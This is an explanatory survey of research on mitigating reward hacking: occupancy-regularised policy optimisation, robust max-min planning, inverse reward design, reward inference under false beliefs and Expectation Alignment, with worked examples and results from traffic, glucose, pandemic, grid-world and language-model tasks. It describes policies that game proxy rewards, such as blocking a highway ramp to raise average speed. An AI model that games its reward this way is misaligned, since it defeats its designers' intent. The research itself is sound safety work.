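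The correlation bound can also be much tighter than Taylor's. A quantilizer that draws from exactly the top 1% of single choices has χ² = 99. Taylor's bound multiplies the omitted harm by 100, while the penalty in the correlation bound scales with √χ², which is about 10. However, the correlation bound requires stronger assumptions, because it uses the spread of the proxy's errors as well as their average.

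### Why the penalty applies to occupancies

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a reference policy when they train on human feedback. The penalty is usually a KL divergence between action distributions, which compares how likely the two policies are to give each response. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a chi-squared divergence between the policies' occupancies.

Small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions is therefore small, whereas a penalty on occupancies directly reflects the time spent at unhealthy levels.

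Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. It holds for any r between 0 and 1, any distance measure from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function that converts the distance into a penalty. For each combination, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy scores better than the reference policy even after the penalty, but earns less true reward.

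In a simplified version of their construction, a robot is on a path beside a ditch. Under the reference policy, it has a 1% chance at each step of entering the ditch, where it stays permanently. Another policy raises the chance to 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, this cuts the share of discounted time on the path from about a half to about a third, although the KL divergence between the two action distributions on the path is only 0.004. The proxy reward is higher in the ditch, while the true reward is higher on the path. Other states, where the two rewards agree, keep the overall correlation at r. If the discount factor moves closer to 1 and the two chances shrink in proportion to its distance from 1, the penalty tends to zero while the lost time on the path stays about the same.

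A designer may find a weight for the action penalty that works in a particular environment, but the theorem shows that no weight is safe in every environment. The two kinds of KL divergence agree for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one response, because the response doesn't affect which prompt arrives. They also agree if each word fragment counts as a separate action, since exactly one sequence of fragments leads to each partial text. They can differ when a language model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its actions then influence its later inputs.

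Chi-squared divergence is preferred to KL divergence because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, that state contributes to the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, about 6.9. At a ratio of 1,000,000, the logarithm only doubles, to 13.8. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself, which grows a thousandfold. If a policy finds a kind of nonsense that earns a very high reward, the reward can therefore still exceed a KL penalty, while the chi-squared penalty is far larger.

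### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

Action probabilities are easy to read off a policy, but occupancies depend on the environment and usually have no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell which of two policies produced a given state and action. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats the following steps:

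1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of records apart. At its optimum, its output is the logarithm of the current policy's occupancy divided by the reference policy's. If a pair turns up three times as often under the current policy, the output is log 3.
3. Exponentiate the outputs to recover the ratios. Their average over the current policy's records, minus one, estimates χ².
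4. Reduce the proxy reward of each state and action by λ/√χ² times its ratio, and update the policy on the reduced rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning method.

The new policy then loses reward wherever it spends more time than the reference policy did. In a check on the diabetes simulator, the discriminator's outputs closely matched the exact log ratios. Exponentiation magnifies large errors, so the researchers capped the penalty on any one step. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

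### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In traffic control, the policy drives some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward is short average commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Without a restriction, the policy stops a car on the ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Highway traffic speeds up because no one merges, which raises the average speed even though the drivers on the ramp never arrive.

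In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19. In glucose control, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The reference policy there imitates a conventional controller. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but every plant appears watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. The language-model task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as a stand-in for the true reward.

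The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Both penalties use chi-squared, and the occupancy penalty covers states and actions together. The last column shows how much of the gap the occupancy penalty closed between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Proxy, no restriction | Reference policy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of gap recovered |
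|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 | over 100% |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not trained | – |

Staying close to the reference policy greatly reduces reward hacking in every environment tested. In glucose control, the unrestricted planner scores −599, far below the reference policy's −72.6, and the occupancy penalty raises the score to −47.6. The action penalty does no better than the reference policy in glucose or pandemic control, but it nearly matches the occupancy penalty in traffic, so its theoretical weakness does not always matter in practice.

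The gains over the reference policy vary much more. In pandemic control, the same penalty recovers only about a ninth of the available improvement. A KL penalty on state occupancies alone did better, scoring −10.24, but still recovered only 21%. This is probably because the best policies for the simulated pandemic are very different from what governments did, so staying close to the reference rules them out. The tomato result exceeds 100% because the penalised policy beat the one trained directly on the true reward, so the column for training on the true reward is a benchmark rather than an upper limit.

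The language-model improvement is also modest. Another model compared responses and chose the chi-squared policy's over the reference policy's 52.8% of the time. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but one of the five runs fell to 11.9%.

All these figures depend on choosing the penalty weight well, and the researchers chose it by looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do in a real deployment. In traffic control, with a quarter of the best weight, the policy went back to blocking the ramp and scored −54.35. In glucose control, with five times the best weight, the policy scored −113.3, worse than the reference policy. The theorem does not explain the glucose result, because a heavier penalty should only bring the policy closer to the reference. Errors in training or in the discriminator probably caused it.

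The best weights were also small by the theorem's standards. In traffic, glucose and the tomato world, the best λ was 0.2σ, which the guarantee covers only if r is at least 0.98. In pandemic control it was 0.02σ, which requires r to be at least 0.9998. Unless the proxies were that good, the guarantee did not cover the policies that performed best.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimises one fixed proxy and subtracts a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng instead allow the true reward to be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Their planner solves a max-min problem, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return over these functions.

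The inner problem, finding the worst reward for a given policy, has an exact solution. In the same standardised units as before, the worst possible true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This comes from splitting the standardised true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes r times the proxy gain, whatever the remainder looks like. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest where the new policy has increased its occupancy. The whole shift in occupancy has squared size χ², and the part that produced the proxy gain accounts for (proxy gain)² of it, so only the other χ² − (proxy gain)² can contribute to a loss from the remainder.

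At r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the two bounds are close:

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Moving further from the reference for the same proxy gain thus turns a guaranteed improvement into a possible loss. Both bounds cross zero where χ² equals (proxy gain)²/(1 − r²), or 2.78 in this example, so the newer formula guarantees no additional improvements. However, it gives the exact worst case, which changes how the planner ranks the policies. The difference between the bounds grows when the proxy is poor. At r = 0.3 and χ² = 2, the older bound is −1.16 and the exact worst case is −0.65.

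Liu, Sun and Zheng also develop a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Limiting rewards to this form rules out worst cases that no designer could have meant. It also produces worst-case weights, so a designer can see which feature would do the most damage if the proxy had misjudged its importance.

In tests on the same five environments, the max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on true reward. Their worst-case advantage is partly expected, since they were trained to maximise worst-case return. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels. The general max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The feature-based version did best at some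 levels but performed worse when the true reward used features missing from its training.

The paper also found a practical fault in ORPO. The original discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training, so it underestimated how unusual some states were, and the policy kept visiting states that the reference policy never visited. The paper therefore trained the discriminator much more in each round and tuned its learning rate. With no other changes, ORPO spent much less time in unfamiliar states and achieved better worst-case returns. An accurate discriminator still requires a lot of data, because the paper's bound on its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

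Even the better-trained discriminators may miss rare events. They flagged no unfamiliar states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and the paper acknowledges that they may have missed some. The worst-case scores also exclude any run that enters a flagged state, so a high score alone does not show that a policy avoids such states. The paper reports the time spent in them separately.

Neither method determines r, and measuring it directly requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but it does not estimate the actual correlation, and they state that no principled method for choosing r exists. Overestimating r can make the guarantee false. With a proxy gain of one standard deviation and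 χ² = 2, a designer who assumes r = 0.8 would calculate a true gain of at least 0.20. If the actual correlation is 0.5, the same policy could lose 0.37.

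## The case for reading the proxy reward as evidence of intent

A planner that stays close to trusted behaviour tends to avoid new routes, even those that cross only terrain the designer has already considered. Inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, instead bases the restriction on what the designer considered. Designers adjust a reward until the machine behaves well in the situations they have in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. A planner can therefore infer a range of rewards that the designer might have meant, rely on the proxy where those rewards agree, and be cautious where they differ.

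The paper compares interpreting a proxy reward to interpreting ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. This inference depends on what else the speaker could have said, just as inferring a designer's intent depends on which other rewards the designer could have written.

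### From one proxy to a range of rewards

The method treats the return of a plan as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. In the training environment, the proxy leads the robot to behaviour with expected feature counts φ̃. If the true weights are w, that behaviour has a true return of w·φ̃, which is each weight times its count, added up. The likelihood of the proxy is

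P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

A proxy is thus more probable when the behaviour it produces in training scores higher under the candidate true reward. The parameter β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0 all proxies are equally likely, and at a high β the designer almost always writes one of the best. The normalising term Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior probability for each w and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward given the proxy.

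Suppose a training map has two routes to a target, and each step has a reward of −1. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the detour takes six steps on dirt. Under the designer's proxy reward, the robot takes the detour. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the true returns are −4 for the direct route and −6 for the detour. If each grass cell carries an extra penalty of 2, the returns are −8 and −6.

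Suppose the designer chooses between only two proxies, one for each route, with β = 1. A designer who doesn't mind grass would write the detour proxy with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12, and one who minds it would do so with probability 0.88. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, observing the detour proxy gives an 88% chance that the designer minds grass. The detour earns −6 under both candidates, so the numerators are equal and the difference comes entirely from the normalising term, which includes the reward for the other proxy's route.

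The normalising term is hard to compute because the designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and finding the behaviour that each one produces means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the results. The other sums over all possible paths in the training environment instead of over proxies. This is equivalent to acting as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces, then applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour.

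### Lava on the new map

In the paper's main example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, but the map where the robot later runs does. No proxy could have sent the robot over lava in training, so the lava count is zero in every term of the likelihood, including the normalising term. Every lava weight therefore explains the proxy equally well. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is as wide as the prior, even though the posterior for grass has narrowed.

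Say the lava weight could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. On the new map, the direct route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and a detour on dirt takes eight.

| Lava weight | Return of the direct route | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |

A planner that takes the proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 and drives through it. Accounting for uncertainty does not change this choice if the planner maximises expected return, because the average of the three weights is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the posterior and pick the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

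### Caution as a restriction on plans

On this map, a plan's worst-case return is its return with a lava weight of zero, minus 10 for each lava cell it crosses. Risk aversion therefore acts as a penalty on unfamiliar terrain, even though nobody specified one. The robot would still cross a lava cell to save more than ten steps. If the prior allowed a lava weight of −1,000, the robot would in practice never cross lava.

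The penalty applies only to features that training left undetermined. On the housing estate, the robot could take route B even if no courier had ever driven it, as long as it crossed only familiar terrain, whereas an occupancy penalty would count against that route. If the designer's tests contained no flower beds, the robot would have reason to avoid route C. But it would still choose route D, because the map is missing a wall and accounting for uncertainty about the reward does not help the robot detect it.

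Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the planner scores each route relative to the direct one, the direct route scores 0 under every candidate, while the detour scores +6, −4 and −14. The detour now has the worse worst case, so the robot drives through the lava, even though the designer's wishes have not changed. A planner that maximised the expected return would choose the same route as before.

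Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first gives the starting position a value of zero under every candidate reward, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure what the designer wants. The second uses the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, and the third compares each plan with all other paths on the map. The second worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

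They also found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole plan. With a limited sample of weights, a whole-plan worst case requires a single sampled reward that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain. Taking the worst case at each step requires only one pessimistic sample per kind of terrain, but it makes the planner more conservative.

### Tests in simulation and with people

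The experiments used grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often a robot entered lava under their method and under a planner that took the proxy reward literally.

In the two simpler conditions, the robot could sense each terrain directly. One tested whether it avoided lava that the proxy had left out. In the other, two sensors gave the same result for every cell in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A proxy that relied on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious planner headed for a target that both sensors registered as one. In both conditions, inverse reward design led the robot into lava less often than the literal reading did.

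The harder conditions removed the terrain labels. In each cell, the robot observed 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were much the same as before. When the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did worse. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the familiar categories, and it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

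No person wrote a reward in the experiments described above. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the inference with people recruited online, 30 on a grid-world task and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Participants adjusted sliders to write either one reward for a whole set of training environments or a separate reward for each. When they wrote separate rewards, the method multiplied the likelihoods of these proxies to infer a common true reward. Across the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret (the true return lost compared with the best plan) in new environments.

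In the grid world, treating the single reward as evidence also led to less regret than taking it literally, though using separate rewards reduced regret further. This result, from people designing rewards, supports the basic idea, but the study tested only the inference. Its planner used the average of the posterior, which would not have avoided the lava in the example above. The participants also saw the path they were meant to produce, whereas designers in practice have to decide what good behaviour looks like.

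When few rewards produced the desired path in a training environment, designing a reward for it took longer but led to lower regret, because success there ruled out more alternatives. The advantage of separate design was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant terrains.

### Errors about the designer

The posterior can include the true reward only if the prior does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that perceives terrain as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of three colour values is unlikely to express what the designer thinks of dirt, grass and lava, so no candidate would be close to the true reward. The method also assumes that a single true reward exists, which some researchers dispute. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the right one, but training also leaves more of them undetermined, which makes the planner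 more cautious.

The model of the designer can also be wrong. In the grass example, increasing β from 1 to 3 raises the probability that the designer minds grass from 88% to 99.8%, on the same evidence. If the designer was careless, this confidence is unwarranted. The likelihood also treats mistakes as random, although designers may make the same one repeatedly. If the training map had contained flowers and the designer had failed to notice the robot driving over them, the inference would count this as evidence that the designer didn't mind.

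A less obvious error is for the robot to be wrong about which options the designer considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In inverse reward design, the options are the proxies in the normalising term. If the designer in the grass example never thought of a proxy that would take the direct route, their choice of the detour proxy is no evidence about grass, yet the robot still arrives at 88%.

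Freedman and colleagues used four grid worlds to measure how much a robot loses when it is wrong about the options a person chose from. The person's choices were demonstrated paths instead of written rewards. A simulated person picked the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the person had picked from another. The table gives the average true return lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual options.

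| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Best path open to the person | Best path only in the robot's assumed set |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.04 | cannot occur |
| Larger | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so the error often did no harm. The average in the last cell is high because of a few very bad outcomes, the worst a loss of 24.7. These can occur when the person's choice is the worst path in the set the robot assumes. In one example, the person had only two paths available, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and plenty of lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

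The paper tentatively recommends assuming that people had many options. If the assumed set includes everything the person could have chosen, and the person had at least two options, the choice cannot be the worst in the set. The approximation that sums over all possible paths is consistent with this, since it compares the proxy's behaviour with every path on the map. But a large set isn't always safe. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The loss was 0.666, almost three times the average for its category.

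### When everything is unfamiliar

Even with a correct model of the designer, worst-case planning treats everything unfamiliar as a threat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. If every route crosses something new, the robot may take a needless detour or not move at all. The researchers expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

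A softer response is to scale rewards down in proportion to the uncertainty about them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

average estimated value / [1 + λ × (uncertainty of the estimates + disagreement among annotators)],

with a weight of one half on each of the two terms in the inner brackets. The first term is the spread among five separately trained value estimates, and the second is the spread among people's ratings of the reward. With λ = 5 and a weighted uncertainty of 1, an action worth 8 scores 1.33, so the planner would prefer a certain value of 2. A sufficiently large reward can still win, which makes this less timid than planning for the worst case.

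Singha tested the method on a 10×10 grid with three traps that paid a high proxy reward but lowered the true return. A standard learning program visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes, compared with 274 for the discounted version. The proxy reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23, as expected for a program that avoids the traps. On a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, but it was still negative even though the goal was worth +10, so the program had learned to avoid harm better than it had learned the task.

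Measuring uncertainty by itself reduced trap visits only slightly. On the smaller grid, the ordinary program made 16.2 visits, and one that estimated both kinds of uncertainty without discounting for them made 13.5. Discounting only for uncertainty in the value estimates reduced visits to 4, and discounting only for uncertainty from the annotators reduced them to 9. Discounting for both reduced them to about zero.

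The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, and the experiment made this true by design, because one of the simulated annotators gave erratic ratings specifically to the traps. If all the annotators had made the same mistake, their ratings would have produced no discount. The formula also has its own version of the reference-point problem. It pulls every value towards zero, so uncertainty makes bad actions look better as well as making good ones look worse. For example, an action with an estimated value of −10 and a divisor of 5 scores −2, which beats an action known to be worth −3.

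### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Another way to reduce timidity is to count missed opportunities as losses. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the rewards that fit the available evidence. They measure how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each reward, and choose the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The best plan under each reward serves as the reference point, so the method doesn't need an outside one.

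In the lava example, the direct route falls 6 short of the detour if lava is worth −10, while the detour falls 14 short of the direct route if lava is worth +10. A planner that must commit to one route would therefore drive through the lava. With possible weights of −100, 0 and +10, the largest shortfall of the direct route rises to 96, and the planner takes the detour. The criterion avoids unfamiliar things only if someone supplies a prior in which their possible harm is much larger than their possible benefit.

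Lazzati and Metelli also use the smallest achievable shortfall to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. In the first version of the example, this shortfall is 6 for a planner that commits to one route. If it is too high, no plan can guarantee an acceptable result, and the designer must either gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that worst-case methods can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. They instead minimise the average shortfall over the rewards that explain an expert's demonstrations. They prove that this is the same as planning with the average of those rewards, which they call the centroid.

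The average depends on how the method weights the candidates. The paper proves that giving equal weight to all rewards with values between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal. It therefore defines a different set of rewards, in which every deterministic policy is optimal equally often in the environment of the demonstrations. This balance may not hold in a new environment.

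For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to every other action there. In states missing from the demonstrations, the paper's algorithm gives each action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. With five actions, any action in an unvisited state earns 0.2, which is more than the planner gets for departing from the expert's action in a visited state. This avoids the paralysis of worst-case planning, but it also removes the reason to go around the lava.

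The paper's simulations show another limit. The researchers took an expert's behaviour from one 10×10 grid and planned in a second where the arrow actions were reversed, so "right" moved the machine left. The resulting policies largely repeated the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. The centroid rewards repeating those actions whether or not they still take the machine where the expert was going.

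## The case for inferring expected outcomes and planning with the machine's real abilities

A person who writes a reward expects certain behaviour from the machine, and that expectation depends on what the person thinks the machine can do. If the person is wrong about which way an arrow action moves the machine, repeating the rewarded actions takes it to the wrong place. Mechergui and Sreedharan's Expectation Alignment framework tries to infer the outcomes the person had in mind, then looks for a policy that reaches them with the machine's real abilities. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) acknowledge in *Goal Alignment* that the idea builds on human-aware planning, a field that began with making machines' behaviour easier to explain.

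### Expectations and the rewards that express them

The framework uses two models of one task, both with the same states and starting state. The person's model contains the actions the person thinks the machine has and the effects they expect those actions to produce. The machine's model contains its real actions and their real effects.

An expectation is a limit on how often the machine visits a set of states. It consists of the set, a comparison sign and a number, and a policy meets it if the policy's total occupancy of those states satisfies the comparison. "Never drive over the flower bed" means an occupancy of zero there, and "reach the door" means an occupancy above zero at the door. Designers can write such limits as constraints, but here the machine has to infer them from the reward. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, people don't simply list their expectations because the list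 may be very long even when a reward fits in a few lines of code, and because people leave out things they believe can't happen, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

A reward is sufficient if every policy the person thinks the machine might choose under it meets all the expectations in the person's model. A sufficient reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the machine's model fails to meet an expectation in that model. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the machine's model, whatever its return under the written reward.

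Suppose both models include the wall, and the person who programs the delivery robot believes it can't climb the kerb around the flower bed. A reward that leaves out flowers is sufficient, because the best route in the person's model is B. It is also misspecified, because the robot can climb the kerb and route C scores higher. Routes A and B are both expectation-aligned.

### The two switches

Correcting the reward is not always possible. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a machine can press one of two switches, after which it can do nothing more. Say the left switch leads to a safe state and the right switch to an unsafe one. The person wants the machine to end in the safe state but has mixed up which switch leads where.

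| Reward | Where the person expects the machine to end | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for the right switch | Safe state | Unsafe state |
| Higher for the left switch | Unsafe state | Safe state |
| Equal | Either | Either |

The first reward looks right to the person but produces the wrong result, and the person would reject the second even though it produces the right one. No reward in the table both looks right to the person and produces the right result, although the machine could easily press the left switch.

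This example proves the paper's first theorem, which states that for some pairs of models and some expectations, every sufficient reward is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward in such cases. They think this rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that applies in both the intended and the actual environment. The expectation, to end in the safe state, does stay the same in both.

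The example works only because the framework attaches rewards to pairs of state and action. The end states have no actions, so only the two presses can earn a reward. If the designer could attach a reward to the safe state, it would look right to the person and would also make the machine press the left switch. The same remedy works whenever the person wants the machine to reach one state and avoid certain others. Rewarding the first and penalising the others heavily enough gives the right result in both models, provided that some policy in each can meet the expectations. The paper's own benchmarks have expectations of this kind and attach rewards to states. The person might still fail to write such a reward, because few people would think to penalise a machine for going where they believe it can't go.

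The theorem can hold even for rewards on states when the expectations are more complicated. Suppose the person wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the bedroom. In the person's model, the robot enters the kitchen first and can either stay there or move to the bedroom for good. In the machine's model, the order is reversed. The reward per step must be higher in the bedroom for the robot to move on in the person's model, but higher in the kitchen for it to move on in the machine's model. A reward for having visited both rooms would solve this, but the state would have to record which rooms the robot had already visited.

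### Reward inference that allows for false beliefs

The theorem applies to a reward that passes directly from the person's model to the machine's, so it does not rule out inferring what the person values while allowing for their false beliefs. An inference method that accounts for the person's confusion of the switches can take the higher reward for the right switch as evidence that the person prefers the safe state, which they think that switch leads to. A planner with the correct model then presses the left switch to reach that state. The person would agree with the preference for the safe state, even though they would reject a reward for pressing left.

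Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tested a very similar case. A simulated person rated a robot's movements on a 7×7 grid with one good corner, worth 5, and one bad corner, worth −5. The person believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. Gong and Zhang's method inferred the person's beliefs and preferences together from the ratings. It recovered the preferences better than methods that assumed the person understood the robot. Those methods could infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

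Beliefs and preferences are generally hard to infer together because different combinations can explain the same evidence. Someone who rewards the right-hand switch may want the safe state and have the switches confused, or may understand the switches and want the unsafe state. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore split the problem in two. Their program first learns how a person thinks the controls work, using demonstrations of tasks with known rewards. It then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, this recovered accurate rewards from demonstrations based on mistaken beliefs about the controls. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

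Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the program inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. It then replaced each player's action with one that would have the effect the player expected. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players' average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The study shows that a program can learn useful facts about real people's false beliefs, though it did not test whether the program could then infer their rewards.

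Another way to separate beliefs from preferences is to ask people to compare short paths. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models each choice as depending on the rewards along a path plus the person's estimate of what will follow. False beliefs affect the estimate but not the rewards. In their test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5×5 grid, but one thought it could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, though it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Comparing paths that ended in the same place made learning faster, because the two estimates then cancelled out.

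Even exact knowledge of a person's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values from their feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study people who give feedback on behaviour they can't fully observe or understand. They prove that such feedback determines the person's values if the person's beliefs about what they have seen span (in the linear algebra sense) all the combinations of relevant features that can occur. For example, if an evaluator never believes that a vase has broken, their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind a broken vase.

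Researchers have also studied what happens when the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that many inference methods do not tolerate any error about the transition probabilities if the inferred reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. According to the paper, a small error should still leave the optimal policies similar. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that small errors in the model of the person did not have this effect under several simulated biases, when certain conditions were likely to hold. These two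 findings differ largely because the first concerns what can happen in the worst case, while the second concerns what happened in those simulations.

Reward inference therefore fails on the two-switch example only if it assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. Expectation Alignment has no advantage here, because it also requires knowing what the person believes. Its output is easier to check, since a person can more easily say whether the machine must avoid a particular place than whether a weight of −3 is right. However, it gives no information about how the person would trade one outcome against another.

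### From a reward to a policy

Mechergui and Sreedharan implement the framework for expectations that require the machine to visit or avoid particular states. They assume that the person wrote a sufficient reward and expects the machine to choose one of its optimal policies. The algorithm uses versions of the linear program over discounted visit counts, here written x(s, a):

maximise Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

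subject to, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × T(s′, a′, s),

with no x(s, a) below zero. Here T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The solution also gives a policy, which chooses the actions in each state in proportion to their values of x. With the person's transition probabilities, the program searches the policies that the person thinks possible. With the machine's, it searches only those that the machine can carry out.

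1. Solve the program in the person's model with the written reward. This gives the return that the person expects.
2. For each state, look for a policy in the person's model that earns this return and visits the state. If none exists, list the state as one the machine may have to avoid. A state that the person wants the machine to avoid must be on this list, since otherwise the reward would not have been sufficient.
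3. For each state, look for a policy in the person's model that earns the same return without visiting the state. If none exists, list the state as one the machine may have to visit.
4. Switch to the machine's model and look for a policy that meets every requirement on both lists. Each requirement has a slack variable, which measures by how much the policy falls short, and the program minimises the total.
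5. If the total is zero, use the policy without asking the person anything. Otherwise, ask about each state with positive slack. If the person confirms a requirement, make it compulsory, and if not, drop it. Then return to step 4.
6. If no policy can meet all the compulsory requirements, report that there is no solution.

In the two-switch example, the person's only optimal plan is to press the right switch and end in the safe state. The machine therefore lists the safe state as one to visit and the unsafe state as one to avoid. Pressing the left switch meets both requirements, so the machine presses it without asking, even though the written reward favours the right switch.

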